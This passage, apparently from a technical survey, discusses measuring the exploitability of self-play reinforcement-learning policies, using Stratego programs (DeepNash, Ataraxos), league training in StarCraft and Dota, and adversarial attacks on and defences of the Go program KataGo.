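The biggest obstacle to tuning is measuring how exploitable the resulting policy is. On a 24-core machine, Rudolph and colleagues' program takes 27 seconds to compute exact best responses in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. At the same rate per information state, the computation would take nearly five million years for simplified no-limit hold'em. Researchers can instead train another agent to exploit each candidate policy, but this adds a second training run per candidate, and the exploiting agent also needs good hyperparameters.

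Match results take less computation than exploitability, but tuning on them can select the wrong policy. Suppose a researcher tunes a rock-paper-scissors learner by its score against a fixed program that plays scissors half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. One set of hyperparameters produces a policy that always plays rock, and another produces an even mix. The first earns 0.25 a round and the second earns 0, so the researcher keeps the always-rock policy, which has an exploitability of 1, and discards the even mix, which is the equilibrium. A tournament among the candidates can fail in a similar way, because the result depends on which candidates take part.

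In Rudolph and colleagues' matches, the six methods with published scores showed no clear cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and the results broadly agreed with exploitability. However, Rudolph and colleagues had used exploitability to select the policies for those matches, so the agreement doesn't show that tuning only on match results would have found the same policies.

### Does PPO still fail with size?

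The benchmark weakens the case that PPO fails because a game is large. With enough regularisation, PPO did as well as any sampling-based method tested in two-player zero-sum games with millions of information states. If PPO fails in a game of that size with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 or less, that is weak evidence that size is the cause, because PPO could also fail with those settings in a small game with a mixed equilibrium.

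But the benchmark doesn't show how PPO's performance changes as games grow, because the five games are of similar size and differ in their rules. It also doesn't contradict the theorems about cycling, because every entropy coefficient in the search was above zero, so none of the PPO runs tested the unregularised method.

Some failures also remain after extensive tuning. In Lanier and colleagues' twenty-step walks, learning failed even with the best settings because random play almost never reached the actions worth learning.

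## What success in very large games shows

A program trained with regularised policy gradients beats the best human players at Stratego, a board game vastly larger than any game in Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark. This is the strongest evidence that size alone does not make policy gradients fail.

### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece, and a player usually wins by capturing the other's flag. Each piece has a rank that stays hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements at more than $10^{33}$, compared with 1,326 possible hands for an opponent in Texas hold'em. Games often last hundreds of moves, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of $10^{535}$ game states.

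The best poker programs search during play by reasoning about every hand the players might hold, which takes more computation as the number of possibilities grows. Gabriele Farina, who co-developed the program that beat the top humans at Stratego, said that such techniques "definitely could not scale" to that game (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash became the first program to play Stratego well. It trained with R-NaD, the method that repeatedly resets its reference policy, and used no search. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place there. Google DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play "converges to a Nash equilibrium" and is therefore very hard to exploit.

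Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. These losses don't disprove DeepMind's claim, because an equilibrium player also loses some games. But R-NaD's convergence proof doesn't cover a neural network trained on Stratego.

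### How Ataraxos trains

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) announced the first superhuman Stratego program, Ataraxos. It uses one policy network to place the pieces and another to move them. Both start from random weights and learn from games between copies of themselves, without a pool of old opponents.

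The move network trains on PPO's clipped objective with two penalties. One limits how far the policy moves from the version that collected the data. The other pulls it toward a fixed reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then picks one of that piece's moves at random. This is close to magnetic mirror descent. At iteration $n$, the strength of the pull and the learning rate are

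$$\alpha_n=\frac{0.05}{n^{0.3}},\qquad \eta_n=\frac{0.5}{n^{1.1}}\ \text{ (kept between } 5\times10^{-6}\text{ and }10^{-4}).$$

For most of its training, Ataraxos lowers its learning rate faster than it weakens the pull, as it should according to the matching-pennies calculation. The exception is the first 2,300 or so of its roughly 42,000 iterations, when the learning rate stays at its upper limit while the pull falls to a tenth of its initial strength. From then until about iteration 35,000, the learning rate falls by a factor of 20 and the pull by a factor of only 2.3.

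When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too slowly, the program remained a weak player. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its policy lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

Training took 163 million games. Even if every starting arrangement was different, training covered fewer than one in $10^{24}$ of the possible arrangements, so the program's skill must come from generalisation. The program trained for a week on 16 graphics processors, and another network, used for search, trained for four days on four processors. Training both cost less than \$8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost \$3 million to \$4.5 million and used about 30 times as many games.

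Training for Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, used a simpler schedule, with a constant learning rate and a pull that stopped weakening after about 560 iterations. The resulting policy, without search, won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked humans. Long annealing is therefore not always necessary, at least in the smaller game.

### Search during play

Before each move in Stratego, Ataraxos uses a separate belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, then runs a search. The network was trained on self-play games, where the training program has access to the true arrangement of the pieces.

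1. Sample possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. Try every legal move in each arrangement, and let the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves. There are about 1,000 of these simulated continuations in total.
3. Average the value network's forecasts at the ends of the continuations, which gives an estimate $\hat q(a)$ for each move $a$.
4. Draw the actual move from the policy

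$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\propto\Big[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{0.002}\,\pi_\theta(a)^{0.02}\Big]^{1/0.022}.$$

This is one more step of magnetic mirror descent, applied only to the current decision. A win counts as 1 and a loss as $-1$. If the move network and the reference policy both give two moves equal probability, but the search estimate for one is 0.05 higher, Ataraxos is about ten times as likely to play that move as the other.

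Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of search in Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%. Search raised the rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Replacing the belief network with guesses that assume a randomly moving opponent lowered it to 2,148. Removing the pull toward the move network's own policy lowered it to 1,733, far below the rating without search. They explain that the search then exploits peculiarities of the move network that other opponents don't share.

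Kubicek and colleagues note that taking a single step limits how much search can increase exploitability, but also how much it can improve play.

### The match results

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks, with a bonus for every win and draw. He knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and return to them. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* provides recordings of all 20. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

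Niemeijer did better at Barrage, where he scored 45% against the policy network and 33% against the version with search. The two scores differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, although he had studied the program's style by the second series.

The team also applied its methods to Dou Dizhu. Without search, its network got exactly the same scores against PerfectDou and DouZero as Fan and Farina report for VRPO. Fan and Farina worked on both projects, so this may be the same network. With search, Ataraxos beat the network alone by $0.107\pm0.012$ points a game.

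### Leagues and past selves

The best-known earlier systems for large video games used more safeguards against cycling. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, to imitate human games, then trained a league of agents by reinforcement learning. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes the agents' three roles.

- Main agents play mostly against past versions of themselves, chosen according to the win rates against them.
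- Main exploiters learn only to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

If a main agent drops a defence it no longer seems to need, an exploiter can learn the corresponding attack and force the main agent to relearn the defence. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, the top tier of human players. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) concludes that self-play alone was not enough for StarCraft. DeepMind's own tests were less clear-cut, because plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, though they were more prone to forget how to beat earlier versions.

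Leagues take a lot of computation to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to rebuild AlphaStar's league with fewer resources and found that a single training period for the exploiters would take more than ten days.

OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, used a simpler pool. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Every ten iterations, a copy of the current agent joined the pool with a high quality score. If the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell and it appeared less often. If the past version won, its score stayed the same, so versions that could still win stayed in use. The developers used past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", where an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor but forgets how to play against others.

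OpenAI Five also trained on very large batches. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) gives their size as about 2.9 million time steps, which would have greatly reduced the noise in each update.

### A video game without a league

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) show in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a pool of opponents isn't always necessary. They used PPO with an entropy bonus to train an agent that played only against its current self, and its only reward was for winning or losing. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players build armies on a grid. Each player sees only the area around their own territory, and both move at the same time. On a 23-by-23 grid, the policy has 4,761 possible outputs per turn, and self-play games last about 730 turns.

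The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It then competed on the game's public ladder, where it finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

Training failed when the players' bases were at least 17 steps apart, as they normally are, because agents that moved at random rarely captured one. Straka and colleagues therefore first placed the bases two to six steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The early stages served the same purpose as Lanier and colleagues' recorded starts.

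An earlier agent for the same game had imitated human experts, trained against a small population and received extra rewards for progress. Its developers reported that without the extra rewards, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. In the new tests, extra rewards still gave a 150-point Elo advantage after 24 hours of training, but this fell to 90 points after 48 hours. Some failures blamed on self-play may therefore come from stopping training too early. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, however, so these results don't show that AlphaStar could have done without a league.

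### Which parts matter

An ablation tests a component by removing it and training or playing again. The table summarises the main tests for the two recent systems.

| Component | Ataraxos in Stratego | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Annealing made a material difference; no test without any pull | Three schedules did about equally well; no test without the bonus |
| Learning-rate annealing | Made a material difference | Three schedules did about equally well |
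| Training on several processors | Much weaker without it, in one run | Not tested separately |
| Search during play | Added 123 Elo points | Not used |
| Pool of past opponents | Not used | Not used |
| Averaged network weights | Similar or better results, with less variation | Added 65 Elo points on average after the early stages |
| Training only on the largest advantages | Faster, and better for the same amount of play | Faster, but no better for the same amount of play |

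Sokota and colleagues didn't retune the other settings after each change, so a version without one component might do better than their tests suggest. Straka and colleagues ran each of their three schedules only once.

Neither project reports a full-scale run without regularisation, which is the most important missing test. The theory and the smaller experiments suggest that such a run would do badly. Neither team trained a version with an opponent pool either, so we don't know whether a pool would have made the programs harder to exploit, though it wasn't necessary for superhuman play in these games.

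Some direct evidence suggests that Ataraxos didn't cycle. Sokota and colleagues saved 22 versions of the program during training and had every pair play at least 2,000 games. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, which isn't what cycling would produce. But this comparison tests Ataraxos only against strategies it had already played, and all the versions could share a weakness that training never exposed.

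### Superhuman play is not equilibrium play

Match results give little information about exploitability. In a game where neither side has an advantage, an opponent's average payoff is, apart from chance, only a lower bound on exploitability. Niemeijer, the best human Stratego player, averaged $-0.7$ a game against Ataraxos. This gives a lower bound of $-0.7$, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. It is still informative that Niemeijer didn't find a reliable way to win in three weeks of looking.

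An opponent that beats a policy on average gives a more useful lower bound on the policy's exploitability. NashPG's developers trained agents to look for such bounds in Battleship and hold'em. Kubicek and colleagues let a Battleship program continue training during play, and it won more than 80% of its games against an opponent that didn't. With equal numbers of games in each seat and payoffs of 1 and $-1$, that opponent's exploitability is at least 0.6. So a policy can look well trained in a large game and still be far from equilibrium.

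Equilibrium play doesn't always win by a lot. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player averages zero even against someone who always plays rock. A large winning margin in Stratego shows that the human opponents made serious mistakes and that Ataraxos exploited them, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes Ataraxos makes.

Suppose a program plays perfectly except after one strange opening, which always leads to a win for the opponent. If ordinary opponents play this opening once in a million games, the program could win every match against them and still have the maximum exploitability of 1. Its self-play games might not reveal the problem, as with the two Austrian actions in Diplomacy. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in superhuman Go programs by training opponents to look for them.

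## Testing whether a learned strategy can be trusted

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a policy for Stratego or no-limit hold'em, but researchers can search for an opponent that beats it. Finding one shows that the policy has a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't show that the policy is sound, because the search may have been poor.

### Training an attacker

The most direct method is to freeze the policy and train a second agent, the attacker, to beat it. Because the policy no longer changes, the attacker faces a single-agent problem without the cycles of self-play. An attacker that solved this problem perfectly would be a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) introduces ISMCTS-BR, a general attacker for two-player zero-sum games that combines reinforcement learning with search.

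The attacker can look up the frozen policy's action probabilities, which helps it guess hidden cards. Suppose a frozen Kuhn poker policy opens by betting every king and half its jacks. An attacker who holds the queen and faces a bet can infer that the opponent has the king with probability 2/3 and otherwise the jack. Calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses a whole chip, so the attacker should call. ISMCTS-BR makes this kind of inference at every decision. It samples hidden cards according to the inferred probabilities and simulates how the game might continue, with the frozen policy choosing the opponent's moves. A network trained on the attacker's own games guides the search.

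Let $\hat b_i$ be the attacker trained to play as player $i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the estimate of exploitability is

$$\hat e(\pi)=\tfrac12\big[u_1(\hat b_1,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,\hat b_2)\big]\le e(\pi).$$

The estimate is only a lower bound because no attacker can earn more than a best response. This holds for an attacker's true average payoff, but luck can push the payoff measured in a set of games above that average. Researchers who train several attackers and keep the most successful one should therefore measure its payoff again on fresh games.

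Timbers and colleagues checked their method, ISMCTS-BR, on policies whose exploitability was already known. In limit hold'em, best responses to a player who acts at random gain 8.8 big blinds per hand, summed over the two seats. ISMCTS-BR gained 7.96 (90% of that). Local best response, an older test that searches only a short way ahead and values positions with a simple poker rule, gained 5.69 (65%).

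### When the attacker is too weak

A poor attacker makes a policy look safer than it is. Timbers and colleagues cite two experiments that used local best response as the attacker in no-limit hold'em. In one, changing the bet sizes it could use raised its winnings against the same policy from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the other, its results ranged from a loss of 867 to a gain of 46, so the policy's weakness showed up in only some versions of the test.

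More computation helps but doesn't guarantee success. ISMCTS-BR used about 132 of Google's specialised machine-learning chips per experiment, but against a no-limit hold'em policy that always raises, it earned only 77% of the estimated maximum, although that estimate may be too high. An attacker that loses every game at first also has little to learn from, because it gets the same reward whatever it does.

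If both sides play each seat equally often, an attacker that loses on average has not found a best response, because it could break even by copying the frozen policy. In Savcı's tests, the attacker lost on average to plain self-play in Animal Shogi and to the best policies in the Coin Game, so these results don't measure exploitability. They can still rank policies if the attacker comes equally close to a best response each time, but a policy may also rank well because it is hard to learn against. Savcı warns that passive play can look robust in games with rare rewards, like the Coin Game, and added board games partly because they always end in a result.

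How long the attackers train also matters. Savcı's board-game attackers had 400 updates, while most of the policies they attacked had 1,000. Yu and colleagues gave their attackers 10,000 updates in liar's dice, Battleship and hold'em, about 4% of the 250,000 used to train each policy. The policy rankings from these attacks broadly agreed with those from matches between the policies, which is some evidence that the attacks were informative. But both tests could miss a weakness if exploiting it requires a strategy that none of the agents found.

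### Cheaper tests

Training an attacker for every saved policy takes a lot of computation, so researchers often rely on match results. Suppose a training run produces three policies for rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$. The table gives each policy's average payoff in four tests.

| Policy | Against a copy of itself | Against a random player | Against the other two policies | Against a best response |
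|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Always scissors | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Even mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies average zero both in self-play and against a random opponent, so neither test distinguishes them. Always-rock scores highest when the three play each other, although an opponent who plays paper would beat it every time. If an always-paper policy is added to the pool, all four policies average zero, so the results still don't single out the even mix.

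Only the last column does, and it depends on an attacker that finds paper. An attacker that tried only rock and scissors could at best draw against always-rock, so the estimated exploitability would be zero.

A fixed opponent is a more useful test in a game where competent play should beat it. In such a game, losing to a random player is a clear sign that the learned strategy is poor, although beating one is only weak evidence that the strategy is good.

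### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes PPO agents that stayed evenly matched with each other while losing the ability to beat a random player. In the game, two agents, Pink and Green, move at the same time on a ten-by-ten grid and paint the squares they enter. An agent can also lock the square it is on so that its opponent can't repaint it. The agent that owns more squares after 250 steps wins.

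The first version of the agent won only 26.8% of its games against a random player after 84,000 training games. Singh traced this to five faults in the program, including a bonus that was awarded again at every step for old locks and outweighed all the other rewards. With these faults fixed, Pink won 73.5% of its games against a random player after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Pink still won about half its games against Green throughout this period, so the self-play results did not show the decline.

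Singh attributes the collapse to overfitting, in which each agent adapted to the other's particular habits until the two reached "a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly-specialised policies". That can't be an equilibrium if only winning and losing count, because the game is then symmetric and zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy would at least break even on average against any opponent. Against a random opponent, Pink averaged below $-0.5$ a game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as $-1$.

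Another possible explanation, which Singh didn't test, is that the agents were learning to collect bonuses at the expense of winning. In training, they earned 0.1 for each square gained and 0.5 for each new lock, in addition to the reward for the game's result. Typical returns were between 5 and 30, although the result was worth only 1. Both agents could earn lock bonuses at once, so the training game wasn't zero-sum.

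The remedy was to replace Green with a random player in 20% of the training games. After 12,000 games, ten runs with this change won an average of 77.1% of their games against a random player, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range of 55.7% to 93.9%.

This evidence is limited. The collapse occurred in a single run, so we don't know how often training without random opponents would fail. The final test also used the same random player that the agents had practised against, so it doesn't show that they were robust to other opponents. And practice against a random player didn't always teach the agents to beat one. In one run that included this practice but left the agents' observations unscaled, the self-play win rate rose to between 97% and 100%, but the agent then won only 12.6% of games against the random player. In another, which replaced generalized advantage estimation with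 plain returns, it won 9.6%.

These results come from one small game and one set of PPO settings. The entropy coefficient was 0.01, which is low by the standards of Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark, and a stronger entropy bonus might have changed the outcome. Still, testing against a fixed opponent takes little effort, and a few hundred such games revealed a failure that did not show up in the self-play win rate.

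### Retraining one agent in a crowd

With many agents, researchers can test for equilibrium by retraining one agent while keeping the others' strategies fixed. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) used this test in a model of how opinions spread through social networks of up to 1,000 people.

The agents in the model try to work out which of two answers is true. Some of them get a noisy hint at the start. In each of 20 rounds, every agent sees its neighbours' previous guesses and then guesses or waits. Its reward is a weighted sum of a term for being right and a term for agreeing with its neighbours. The agents learn by independent PPO.

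After training, the policies looked stable. Seier and colleagues then picked three agents at random and retrained each one separately, starting from a new network. The average gain in reward was as high as 20%, and it was largest when the reward gave more weight to being right. This means the population had not settled at an equilibrium.

Three agents are enough to establish that, but not to find the largest possible gain, and the retrained agents may not have found their own best responses either. In the original training, all the agents shared one network, which received each agent's identity as an input, whereas each retrained agent had its own network. Some of the 20% gain may therefore reflect the limits of a shared network rather than a failure of the learning process to converge.

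### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that very strong programs can have serious weaknesses comes from attacks on KataGo, a leading public Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, but not with PPO. It chooses moves with a search and trains its network to imitate the search's choices. Go also has no hidden information, so good play doesn't require randomising. The attacks are therefore evidence about self-play in general and don't show PPO circling a mixed equilibrium.

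In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The attackers used those queries to predict KataGo's replies during their own search. To avoid losing every game, the attackers practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

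The first attacker faced KataGo playing without search, and got it to pass too early and lose on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. If the attacker did equally well with both colours, KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

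More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer. Its own estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning, because they usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle is hard to reconcile with Czarnecki and colleagues' idea that cycles shrink among the strongest strategies in a game like Go. Their account may still describe the strategies that players normally use, since neither strong humans nor self-play had explored the attacker's strategy.

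Other programs besides KataGo have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker developed by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% against one that searched 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues' own attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

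### Defences that stopped only the known attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect Go programs. They trained new attackers against each defended program, a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, they started some self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had won none of 50 games against a new version that searched 32 positions per move, so its true win rate was below about 6%, with 95% confidence. But this limit didn't apply to other attackers. After more training, the same attacker won 47% of its games against the same version, even though that version now searched 4,096 positions per move.

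Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, with similar results. They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With modest search, KataGo learned to beat nearly all the earlier attackers, and each new attacker could beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Tests against only past opponents would have shown steady progress on both sides. But the final KataGo still lost to the final attacker, and to a new attacker that used less than 5% of its training computation.

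The table shows how often attackers won against KataGo before and after these two defences.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
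| December 2023, same defence | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, same defence | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

With the defences, attackers needed more training to reach a given win rate, and they won less reliably when KataGo searched more. But most successful attacks still used a ring, with changes in its size, its position or the stones inside it. A person who understands the original attack can easily handle these variations. KataGo apparently learned to recognise the examples in its training without learning the general idea behind them.

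The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only opponents that play the same way may never need to evaluate these rings correctly. They reached this conclusion by elimination and didn't compare self-play with a completely different training method.

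If they are right, the problem is close to the one in Diplomacy, where France never learns to guard against an attack that Austria never finds. Regularisation toward a reference policy might not solve it. It can keep a learner mixing among known strategies, but random moves are very unlikely to produce a ring attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that regularised methods like the one behind DeepNash, or training with populations of agents, might make programs more robust, but neither Go study tested these approaches.

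### Are real opponents best responders?

One objection to all these tests is that real opponents rarely play best responses. Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. Seier and colleagues note, in discussing their social-network model, that researchers dispute how well Nash equilibria predict human behaviour, and that reinforcement learning has predicted it better in some experiments. A population of agents that misses equilibrium can therefore still be a good model of people.

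That defence is reasonable for a model that describes people, but weaker for a policy that has to act against them. The Go attacker succeeded even though its quality of play was nowhere near that of a best response. A Go expert on the research team then studied its games and learned the strategy without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the same attack on several other programs.

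An exploit that opponents rarely find by accident can become common once some of them learn to use it deliberately. Suppose ordinary opponents stumble on a winning trick in one game in a million. If one player in 10,000 learns the trick and uses it in every game, it will cause about 100 times as many losses as the accidents do. This increase could not have been predicted from past results, because they came from games against players who didn't know the trick.

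### Negotiation, security and markets

None of these experiments involved a real negotiation, security system or market, so any conclusions about those settings are inferences. These inferences depend on what opponents can learn about the policy, how often they can try again, and whether one side's gain is the other's loss.

Security is the application most like the Go experiments. An intruder and a guard have largely opposed interests, and the intruder may be able to probe a fixed patrol plan many times or practise on a copy of it. The plan's average results against past intruders are then a poor guide to how it will do against the next one. A team that deploys a learned patrol policy would need to keep training new attackers against it, including after each repair, because the Go defences worked mainly against attacks the program had already faced. Keeping the policy secret may slow an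 attacker down, but some of the Go attacks also worked on programs the attacker had never been able to query.

Wang and colleagues say similar failures could be serious in automated financial trading. Traders often test a strategy on recorded prices, which is like playing it against a fixed opponent. In a live market, other traders can react to the strategy's orders and learn to anticipate them. A market also has many participants and isn't a two-player zero-sum game, so even a true equilibrium strategy wouldn't be guaranteed to avoid losses. Training an attacker in a market simulator could reveal some weaknesses if the simulated traders respond realistically.

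In a negotiation, a single exploitability figure can understate the harm to the policy being tested, because it measures only the attacker's gain. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a player who switches from cooperation to defection against a cooperator gains 2, while the cooperator loses 3. It therefore makes sense to train two attackers, one that maximises its own payoff, as a selfish negotiator would, and one that minimises the policy's payoff. The second attacker gives a worst case that may be unrealistic, because few people would ruin their own deal just to hurt the other side.

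Negotiators also need to cope with partners who haven't learned the same habits. Seier and colleagues rewarded their agents for agreeing, so the agents could have learned to give the same answer immediately, whatever their hints suggested. The researchers prevented this by randomly swapping the labels of the two answers for each agent, in both training and testing. Negotiating agents trained together could develop similar private conventions, and their results with each other would then be a poor guide to how they would do with a stranger. The Diplomacy program DORA had this kind of problem with agents that played like humans. A test for a negotiating policy should therefore include people and partners from separate training runs, as well as attackers.
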